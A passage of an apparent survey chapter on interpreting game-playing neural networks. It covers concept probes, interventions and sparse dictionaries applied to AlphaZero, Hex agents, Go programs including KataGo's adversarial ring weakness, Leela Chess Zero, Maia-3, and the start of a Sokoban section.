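Shapley values should add up to the R² of the whole formula. With the remaining terms included, they add up to 1.00 for the handwritten function, as they should, but to 0.75 for the network. The 0.75 doesn't fit the figure of less than 50 percent. At least a quarter of the network's evaluation, and perhaps more than half, lies outside the handwritten terms. The share could be quite different for AlphaZero, which is a different network trained in a different way.

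Probes gave similar results. Pálsson and Björnsson found that every concept was easier to read from the network's first hidden layer than from its input. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly changed. Material was easy to read at every stage of the game, but king safety and threats generally scored low.

They then looked at positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides. The handwritten function often overestimated the danger to a king when a rook or queen could attack it immediately, while the network's estimates were more realistic. The network was also better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. It has no policy head, so a network can learn to recognise such tactics from evaluating positions alone. The preprint on AlphaZero had suggested that its network learned to look ahead because of the policy training.

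Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network must have some concept of king safety, because it evaluates attacks well, but not the one in Stockfish's formula. They base the first claim on their own inspection of selected positions. Confirming it would require a better formula for king safety that matches the network on new positions. Until then, a low score for "king safety" is evidence that the network does not represent Stockfish's definition, but the network may still represent what players mean by the term. Even a perfect set of human formulas would find only concepts that people already have. Because of this limit, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches the network for concepts without starting from human ones.

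## Hex and Go: labels from board patterns and from players' comments

The chess probes showed which formulas researchers could read from AlphaZero's activations, but nobody checked whether its play depended on them. A parallel study of the board game Hex combined probes with positions that the Hex agent loses unless it plays as a given concept requires. In Go, researchers took some of their labels from comments players wrote about real games.

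### Hex and the bridge

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of six-sided cells. Black wins by connecting the top of the board to the bottom with a chain of pieces, and white by connecting left to right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a game cannot end in a draw.

The simplest useful pattern is the bridge, in which two black pieces don't touch but have two empty cells between them. If white plays in one of these cells, black plays in the other, so white cannot separate the pieces. The label "bridge" describes both the pattern and the correct reply to an attack on it.

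In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that another researcher had trained with AlphaZero's method to play Hex on a nine-by-nine board. Its network has eight fully connected layers of 512 units. Playing black, the agent won 92 percent of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

They took nine concepts from guides for human players and wrote each as a template, a fixed pattern of cells. Four are connections in the middle of the board, including the bridge, and one connects a piece to an edge. Two are ladders, where an attacker pushes along an edge and the defender has to block every move. The last two describe cells that nobody should fill: dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever takes them, and captured cells, which effectively belong to one player already.

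### Probes and scrambled boards

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. Boards with the concept contained the template somewhere, plus random opposing pieces. Boards without it had the same number of pieces, but the template's pieces were scattered. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two kinds apart.

To calculate selectivity, they needed a control task. They scrambled every board by moving the contents of its cells according to the same random rule, then trained new probes on the resulting activations. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex.

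This control suits a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for one arrangement of the cells, so a large selectivity must come from what the network learned. But scrambled boards are unlike any the trained network has processed in play. If it processes them badly, the control score falls and selectivity is overstated. The boards without a concept are also rather easy to recognise. Two scattered pieces usually end up far apart, so a probe could find most bridges by detecting two black pieces close together.

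Each concept had two versions. In the short-term version, chains connected the template to the edges of the board, so using the concept won the game. In the long-term version, the template stood alone. Selectivity was high for short-term concepts, slightly lower for long-term ones, and lower still for dead and captured cells. The two ladder concepts were easy to detect but had low selectivity. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders, which lie along the edges, have few possible arrangements, so a probe can do well even on scrambled boards.

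Probes read short-term concepts best from the final layers and long-term concepts best from the middle ones. The same was true of smaller networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need information from the whole board or may affect the next move more directly. A third possibility is that the added chains make the position almost won. The final layers have to represent how close the position is to a win for the value output, whatever pattern completes the chain.

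### Positions the agent loses without the concept

Lovering and colleagues built behavioural tests, which check what the agent plays, with 100 positions for each concept. For the bridge, they connected a black bridge to both edges and added white chains that reached it from either side. White plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells. Black wins if it replies in the other, and otherwise white wins. For dead and captured cells, the agent continued the game against itself and passed the test if it never filled one of those cells.

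The positions had to be this forcing because training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one hand-made position, black could win at once, but the search usually chose a move that formed a bridge and won a turn later. So an agent that ignores a concept in a won position may do so because it can win without it.

By the end of training, the agent used all seven connection and ladder concepts to win. In a quarter of the tests for dead and captured cells, it still filled a cell it should have left alone. This is weaker evidence of a missing concept than a lost game would be, because a wasted move makes no difference once the result is decided. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a cruder rule, "interrupt the opponent's nearly finished chain", would pass all the tests for the seven connection and ladder concepts. That rule alone would not explain why the agent's scores differed somewhat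 between concepts.

Lovering and colleagues repeated the probes and tests at 21 checkpoints during training. Play began to improve about halfway through, first in the moves chosen by the search and then in those favoured by the policy alone. Probe accuracy began to rise after that, so the search used the concepts before the network measurably encoded them. In the bridge test, the reply at B wins immediately, so a search can find it by trying it, even if nothing in the network represents a bridge. Training then teaches the policy to imitate the search. The order depends on how researchers define the start of an improvement. Lovering and colleagues used a rise of 5 percent over the baseline for two measures that are not directly comparable.

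A fully connected network also has to learn which cells are neighbours. Lovering and colleagues compared the first-layer weights for each pair of cells and found that the pairs with the most similar weights came to match the real neighbours almost exactly. The agent learned this layout at about the same time as the concepts, rather than before them.

Lovering and colleagues did not edit the activations to test whether what the probes detect affects the agent's play. They also did not check whether the agent misplays the bridges that the probe misses. Edits like those in Othello-GPT could test for such an effect.

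### Words from Go reviews

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A move that leaves a group with one liberty is called atari. An eye is an empty space enclosed by one player's stones, and a group with two eyes is alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture it.

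Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 9,524 Go games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players, with 458,182 comments. They used rules to label each position for four board patterns: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. A wall, for example, was four or more stones of one colour in a row. They also labelled each position by whether its comment contained each of 30 common Go terms, and used 60 ordinary words as controls.

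The researchers trained linear probes on two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played like a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program trained by self-play. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random position with the label above a random position without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

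The rule-based patterns averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. The Go terms averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, but individual words varied widely:

| Word in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| joseki | standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| opponents | ordinary word | 0.85 | 0.89 |
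| ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| wall | stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Words in players' comments are noisy labels for what is on the board, because reviewers mention things that never happened in the game and leave out what both players can see. Some Go terms also have everyday meanings. For example, "me" can mean an eye, but it is more often a pronoun.

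Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 positions contain an atari. Reviewers use the word for 300 of these, and also for 200 positions without one, perhaps to warn of a later threat. A probe that detected every atari perfectly would respond to 60 percent of the positions with the word and 18 percent of those without it. Its AUC would be only 0.71, close to the real scores for "atari". A low score for a comment word is therefore weak evidence about whether the network represents the concept.

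High scores are also hard to interpret. In ELF OpenGo, "opponents" scored higher than every Go term except "pincer", even though the word doesn't name anything on the board. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words tend to appear alongside particular Go concepts. If so, the probe may detect the kind of position in which reviewers use the word. The same could be true of "pincer" and "joseki", which belong mostly to the opening. A baseline that uses only the number of stones would show how much of their scores comes from the stage of the game.

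Across words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, although the networks differ in design, training and strength. This suggests that the scores depend largely on how predictable a reviewer's words are from the board position, whichever network is used. Still, the probes detected some information about Go terms, which were clearly more predictable than control words, and more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

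The rule-based patterns were easiest to read from early layers, and the comment words from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that comments describe more abstract patterns. But reviewers tend to discuss which move to play, and later layers are closer to the network's choice of move. This could also explain the result.

### Changing one stone

A more direct way to test a word is to change the board so that the word no longer applies. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) did this in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, using a language model trained to play and discuss Go. They trained it further on Tomlin's comments, with added labels derived from rules. They then made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone. In each pair, the same move was atari in the first position but not in the second.

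The model labelled the move "atari" in 72.7 percent of the first positions, but also in 59.6 percent of the second positions. It got both positions right in only 14.6 percent of pairs. It probably responded to groups that were short of liberties but did not reliably detect whether exactly one liberty would remain.

The wrong label was also associated with worse move choices. In the second positions, the move was a serious mistake. When the model clearly preferred either this move or a good alternative, it chose the mistake 90.8 percent of the time if it had labelled the move "atari" and 50 percent of the time if it had not. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label caused the preference, and a misreading of the board could produce both.

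### Labels supplied as inputs

Ladders were the hardest of Tomlin's four patterns to predict. In Go, a ladder is a series of ataris that can run across the whole board, and a single distant stone can determine whether it works. Finding this information inside a network would be impressive if the network had computed it.

The network in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, receives some board-pattern labels as input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, by KataGo's developer David Wu (2020), lists 18 input planes. Three mark stones with one, two or three liberties. Others mark stones that a ladder can capture, moves that catch the opponent in a ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing. An ordinary program computes these features before the network runs.

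A linear probe could read "this stone is caught in a ladder" from one number in the network's input. A probe on the input alone would already score 1, the maximum, so a perfect score on the network's activations would not show that the network had learned the concept. Training targets can also supply labels. KataGo is trained to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, so a probe that found "territory" would partly be finding something the developer had trained the network to predict.

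KataGo can learn without the extra inputs, but without them and two small adjustments to the end of the game, it needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Leela Zero, another strong program, doesn't receive ladder information. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a forum post, reports that a very small set of components is causally responsible for Leela Zero's judgement of ladders. This is better evidence of a learned concept than any ladder probe on KataGo could be.

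Researchers can also avoid choosing a label in advance. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, removed stones from a position and measured how KataGo's value changed. For two stones a and b, the basic form of their measure is

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither)

where v is white's advantage according to the network. The result is zero if each stone contributes separately. Professional players could explain some of the patterns that mattered most, but not others. One group of three stones counted in white's favour, while another that shared two of those stones counted in black's. The network may use patterns that players have no word for, but removing stones also creates positions unlike those from real games, where its values may be unreliable.

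### Circular groups

KataGo plays Go far better than any professional, but it can misjudge whether a group is alive, which is one of the first things a Go player learns to judge. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such a case by training an opponent specifically to beat KataGo.

The opponent makes a small living group inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The opponent then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring but plays elsewhere. Its value output typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

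The opponent won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million. Yet the opponent loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned its method from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The opponent also sometimes beat ELF OpenGo, one of the networks in Tomlin's study, without having trained against it.

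The error seems to depend on the ring. In a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post, David Wu reported that KataGo's misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. He proposed that the network counts liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. Suppose four stones in a row have 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties. The running total is 1, 1, 3, 4, which is correct at the last stone. If the stones formed a ring, the total would return to the first stone and continue 5, 5, 7, 8, and KataGo would judge a group in danger to be safe.

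Small rings, such as those around a single eye, are common enough for the network to learn separately. Wu estimated that large ones occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games. A network could therefore misjudge every large ring and still score almost perfectly on a probe for "living group" that used positions from ordinary games, even though it had learned a narrower concept than the one players have.

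Wang and colleagues also compared activations for two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. These channels might represent the ring, or they might represent the mistaken evaluation that the group is safe. Only an intervention could distinguish the two, and Wang and colleagues left the mechanism for further study.

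Attempts to fix the fault have only partly worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: adding ring positions to KataGo's training, alternating between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. The first two stopped the attacks used in training, but new attackers won with rings of other shapes and sizes. People find all these variants about equally easy to handle. If the network had learned the general concept from the new examples, it should have handled the variants too.

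The transformer lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained attacker. This is evidence that convolutional layers aren't the only cause, because a transformer can combine information from distant points directly. Large rings are rare in self-play, which could explain why both designs fail. Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. Their games show only that the programs don't use such a feature reliably. Some activations could still distinguish a closed ring from a broken one.

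One of their attackers won without a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones that KataGo then could not recapture, because doing so would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo's input marks every move that this rule forbids on the current turn, but KataGo had to foresee that its recapture would be illegal on a later turn. Supplying a label directly to a network therefore does not ensure that the network can predict when the label will apply.

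## Leela Chess Zero: future moves and features named by rules

The AlphaZero chess study tested labels for the current position on the board. Researchers have edited the activations of Leela Chess Zero's public networks to test whether the networks represent future moves. They have also used the rules of chess to check names for the networks' features.

### One list of activations per square

Leela's recent networks are transformers, like Othello-GPT, but they have a list of activations for each of the 64 squares instead of for each move played. Each list initially records the piece on its square, and attention heads then pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one takes from the other, for a total of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. At the end, the policy scores a move using only two squares, the source that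 the piece leaves and the target where it lands, so researchers have good reason to look for information about a move on those squares.

These networks play very well without search. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the network they studied, BT4, as grandmaster-level. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) were more cautious about an earlier network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They cited a slightly smaller network whose online rating passed 2600, clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

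### A move two turns ahead

Chess players often justify a move by what follows it. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, white puts a knight on g6, black has to take it with a pawn, and white's rook gives mate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn separately, so the rook's move is the third. A network could find the knight move because it resembles sacrifices that worked in training, or because the network represents the rook's later move.

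The researchers wanted positions that simple patterns would not be enough to solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those in which Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50 percent probability and a much smaller Leela network gave none of them more than 10 percent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent before filtering, the reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

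For each puzzle, they made a second board by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece. They chose a change that made Leela much less likely to choose the correct move but hardly affected the small network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original board and patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time.

Patching mattered most on the altered square in early layers and on the first move's target square in late layers. In the middle layers, the third move's target square stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

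Another experiment makes it less likely that h4 matters for a simpler reason, such as being open and near the king. Some of Leela's heads have weights that follow the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except to the square the rook came from. Blocking the heads for the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. Leela's choice of first move therefore seems to depend on what a particular piece could do from a square it has not reached yet.

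One head in layer 12 appears to bring this information to the first move's target. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so Leela probably has other ways to move the information. When the first two moves landed on different squares, nearly all the effects in the study were weaker, and removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing this one.

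Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the target of the third move. Apart from a constant, it gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t))

where h(y) is the list of activations for that square, h(t) is the list for the first move's target, and U and V are learned tables of weights. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12 it was right in 92 percent of test puzzles, compared with 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random weights.

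The probe's 15 percent accuracy on the random copy shows that it cannot compute the answer by itself, but that baseline is probably too low. A rule such as "the square where a piece could give check after the capture" might predict many third moves. A probe on the small network would be a better baseline, because that network detects simple patterns but fails these puzzles. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence than the probe's 92 percent accuracy.

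### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. The head in layer 12 stood out in these puzzles and mattered less in the rest. In 111 puzzles, two heads in layer 11 had more effect, and in 122 and 123 puzzles no head had much effect. "Look-ahead head" is therefore a fair name for the layer 12 head only in 112 puzzles.

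In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect for the pattern 11223 and hardly any for 11233. Probes could still predict the seventh move's target, with low accuracy but better than on a random network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Altering squares that mattered for one line often led Leela to choose the other. Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per puzzle, so Cruz's result is better evidence that Leela considers more than one line.

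### Correct moves that the last layers drop

A network can represent a winning line and still play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied Leela's policy head to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In one puzzle, the top choice was a queen move at the input, a capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9 and a rook move at layer 12. The correct knight sacrifice ranked first only at the final output. In a tournament between these intermediate policies, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,117 with three layers remaining and 2,268 at the output. The policy head was trained only on the last layer's activations, so a strange choice from an early layer may partly result from the head decoding that layer poorly.

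They then collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The tests from the original look-ahead study gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on puzzles that Leela solved. The correct solution included a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of these puzzles, and Leela played a quiet move instead of the correct one in 68.3 percent.

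Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used Stockfish's handwritten formulas, as the AlphaZero study had. For a formula c and a policy π, they computed

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(now)]

which is the average change in, say, king safety if the move is drawn from that policy. Later layers increasingly preferred moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it cared less about the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, and random directions helped much less.

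The shift also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it did more than restore lost answers. Over three quarters of the lost solutions were checks, and a similar share were captures. Any push towards forcing moves would therefore help. The experiment is good evidence that the last layers are biased towards quiet moves, but weaker evidence that "safety" is the right name for that bias.

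### Features that a rule can check

These studies began with a label and looked for it in the network. A sparse dictionary supplies features that nobody has named yet. The version used on Leela computes

z = TopK(Wx + b)
ŷ = Dz + d

where x is the list of activations for one square. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. If K is 2 and the numbers are 0.1, 3, 0.5 and 2, only the second and fourth features are active. The table D turns them into an approximation ŷ of what that part of the network would have produced.

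In chess, researchers can turn a feature's proposed name into a rule that a program checks on every square, which was not possible for the hand-named features in CoinRun. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of all squares satisfying the rule that the feature is active on. If a feature is active on 50 squares, 45 of which hold an opponent's knight, and the test positions contain 90 such knights, the name "opponent's knight" has 90 percent precision (45/50) and 50 percent recall (45/90). The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.64 in this example.

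In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such rules to score whole dictionaries. They worked with the published Othello-GPT and a similar network trained on written records of 16 million human chess games. For chess they wrote 768 rules, one for each type and colour of piece on each square. "Coverage" is the average, across all rules, of the best F1 score that any single feature reaches. For "reconstruction", they picked out features with at least 95 percent precision on 1,000 games, used them to rebuild the boards of 1,000 other games, and calculated the F1 score of the result.

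| Game and score | Dictionary, random network | Dictionary, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An appendix gives lower chess scores for the dictionaries, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but reconstruction is still higher. This is because many features describe combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. If the pawn is on e4 in 400 positions and this feature is active in 100 of them, its precision for the pawn is perfect but its recall is only 25 percent, so it adds little to coverage. Several such features together can still identify the pawn in all 400. The network's features therefore don't divide the board into single pieces as the rules do. The dictionaries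 also lose some information, since they score below the linear probe.

Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces on their starting squares because, in the opening, knowing how far the game has gone is enough to place most pieces, a problem similar to Garg's floors. With those pieces included, a dictionary for the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction. Without them, it scored 0.01.

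The same caution applies to their rules for chess strategy. The best feature for "has the bishop pair" had an F1 score of 0.86, but a dictionary for a random network reached 0.81. "In check" had a perfect score, but the written record marks every check with a plus sign just before the network has to reply. The best features for forks and pins, which are harder to guess from the record, reached only 0.38 and 0.33. Linear probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67, so the network may not represent these two clearly.

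### Broad names and narrow features

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues applied dictionaries to every layer of BT4. They used transcoders for the parts of the network that process each square separately and a similar kind of dictionary for the attention heads. Each kind had 16,384 features per layer, with 30 active on any square. The dictionaries reproduced at least 60 percent of the variation in every part of the network, but the features don't capture all of its computation.

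Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their active squares looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's own units 2.05. The players also judged the transcoder features more complex than the units (2.25 against 1.45). Consistent examples make a feature easier to name but don't show that the name is accurate, so Lin and colleagues tested a selection of features with rules.

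| Name | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn can capture this piece | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square that own bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one here | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Own queen or rook could give mate here | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Target square of the most probable move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
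| Source square of the most probable move | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

In 10,000 positions there are 10,000 source squares, one for the most probable move in each position. The last feature has 1.7 percent recall, so it is active on 170 of them. Its precision is 88.0 percent, so it is active on about 193 squares in total, 23 of which are not source squares. That precision is far above chance, since a randomly picked square would be the source only once in 64 times. But if "source square" fully described the feature, it would be active on all 10,000 source squares, and it is inactive on 9,830 of them. The feature must respond to something not covered by the name that separates the 170 from the others.

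A narrower rule could capture it. Suppose 160 of the 170 were rook moves in endgames, and the positions contained 200 source squares of that kind. The name "source of a rook move in an endgame" would have 83 percent precision and 80 percent recall, and would be much more useful for predicting when the feature is active. Lin and colleagues also attribute low recall to features being more specific than the rules. Their threshold lowers recall too, because they ignored any activity below a tenth of a feature's maximum.

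The "opponent's knight" feature is active on every opponent's knight in the 10,000 positions and nowhere else. However, the network's input already marks these knights, and the feature is in the first layer. Its name is therefore the least informative in the table about what the network has learned, even though it is the most accurate. The bishop and pawn features are more informative because the network had to combine several squares to compute them.

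A rule can also test for less than the feature's name implies. The name for the queen and rook feature in layer 13 refers to checkmate, but its rule only tests whether the piece could give check there, so the scores apply to check rather than checkmate. Lin and colleagues computed all of these scores on positions from the dictionaries' training data, whereas Karvonen and colleagues chose features on one set of games and scored them on another.

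### A missed mate in one

To explain a particular move, Lin and colleagues build what they call a reasoning pathway. They remove each active feature in turn, record how much the move's probability changes, and keep the features with the largest effects. They then remove each of the kept features, measure the effect on later ones, and use the results to draw a diagram of the features that lead to the move.

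The main example is a position where White can checkmate in one move. The queen on h3 takes a pawn on h7, supported by a bishop on d3, and a black knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending the pawn. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and slightly preferred capturing the knight with a pawn.

Some features in the pathway worked as their names suggest. One marks squares that an opponent's rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 percent. Three attention features carry the information that the bishop on d3 controls h7. Cutting that connection lowered the probability to 23.4 percent.

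To explain why the network hesitated, they turned to white's own pawn on g2. They removed it from the board, and separately removed the feature that marks it:

| Move | Original | Without the pawn | Without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes knight on g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes on d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overvalues the pawn's defensive role. They argue that when the pawn is there, BT4 treats the queen as protected and the position as stable, which makes it less sensitive to an immediate win.

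The near-identical columns show that the feature carries the information that there is a pawn on g2, but they don't show why the pawn matters. Removing the pawn also makes the two other moves much less attractive, perhaps for sound reasons, because it exposes white's king. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that the mate's probability would still have risen to nearly 70 percent if its own score had stayed the same and only the other moves' scores had changed. Much of the effect could therefore come from the network correctly lowering its scores for two moves that are worse without the pawn.

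Intervening on the proposed intermediate steps had small effects. Suppressing a "queen exchange" feature, which is supposed to indicate that the queen is protected, raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points. Copying a feature for threats from an enemy rook or queen to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Removing the pawn feature raised the probability of the mate by 62 points, so the tested steps leave most of that effect unexplained.

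One position is enough to show that this pawn affects this choice, but not that BT4 generally overvalues defence. The network solved 99.6 percent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles, which leaves about 80 failures. Researchers could remove the features for pawns near the king in all 80 and compare the results with those from removing features for other pawns, and with positions where the alternatives stay equally good. Sandmann and colleagues studied thousands of puzzles and found that 45.6 percent of the lost solutions led to mate, which makes a cautious bias more plausible. But they used a different Leela network and located the bias in its last layers, so their result doesn't confirm the explanation based on the pawn.

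Across many positions, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two top-ranked moves. On average, the two moves shared 7 percent of the combined set, or 13.7 percent when both started from the same square. They describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. Part of the separation follows from the network's design, because the policy scores each move using that move's starting and destination squares.

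Another of their cases has the same moves as the puzzle described earlier, with a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mate on h4. Its pathway included features for rook attacks on h4. This finding, from a different network and a different method, also supports the claim that Leela represents the later rook move.

### Features and skill in Maia-3

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (May 2026) described a square-by-square design that they used for both Leela and Maia-3, a network that predicts human players' moves. Given the players' ratings, Maia-3 predicted 57.1 percent of moves correctly. Because it learned from human games, finding human concepts in it would be less surprising than finding them in Leela.

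Monroe and colleagues trained transcoders on two middle layers of an earlier version of the network and annotated the first 20 features from each. Feature order is arbitrary, so this avoids picking the best examples. Of the 38 annotations they list, 6 read "not interpretable". Others are specific, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop. A few join unrelated things, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". Monroe and colleagues named the features from their most active squares and did not test the names with rules. Lin and colleagues tested their names but chose which features to present, so neither study shows what share of a dictionary has an accurate name.

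A name for an attention head can also be accurate in only some positions. In this design, each head adds two sets of scores, one from an ordinary comparison of squares and one that adapts to the geometry of the position. In one head of the Leela version, the geometric scores covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game but mainly king moves in the endgame, so calling it a "king head" would be accurate only then.

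Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that the rating given to Maia-3 has a similar effect. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in a 23-million-parameter version, measured how much the score of a given move changed, and computed the average depth of the effect:

depth = Σ (layer × change) / Σ change

If removing heads in layer 2 changes the score by 3 and removing heads in layer 6 changes it by 1, the depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 3. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500, with the weights unchanged, increased the depth by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once. The increase for similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks was 0.52 to 0.55 layers.

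One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. As the rating rose, two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential, and at 2500 they accounted for 30 percent of the total effect on knight forks. A researcher looking for "the fork head" could choose a different one depending on the rating. Litman also found increases for quiet moves and blunders, so part of the shift is not specific to forks. The shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one, which suggests that the deeper heads' role is not to look further ahead.

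## Sokoban: plans read from and written into a recurrent network

In the chess puzzles, Leela's choice of move depended on a move two turns later. A typical Sokoban level takes about 30 moves, and researchers have looked for the whole route inside a network.

### An agent without a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner stays there, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

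In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained agents on levels with four boxes. The agents get a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box they push onto a target. They lose 1 for each box they push off a target and a small amount for every step. They have no tree search like AlphaZero's and no built-in learned model of the game like MuZero's.

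The network is recurrent, so it keeps some activations from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through its three convolutional layers in sequence three times. Researchers call each pass a tick. In every layer, each square of the level has its own 32 activations, which are an obvious place to look for information about that square.

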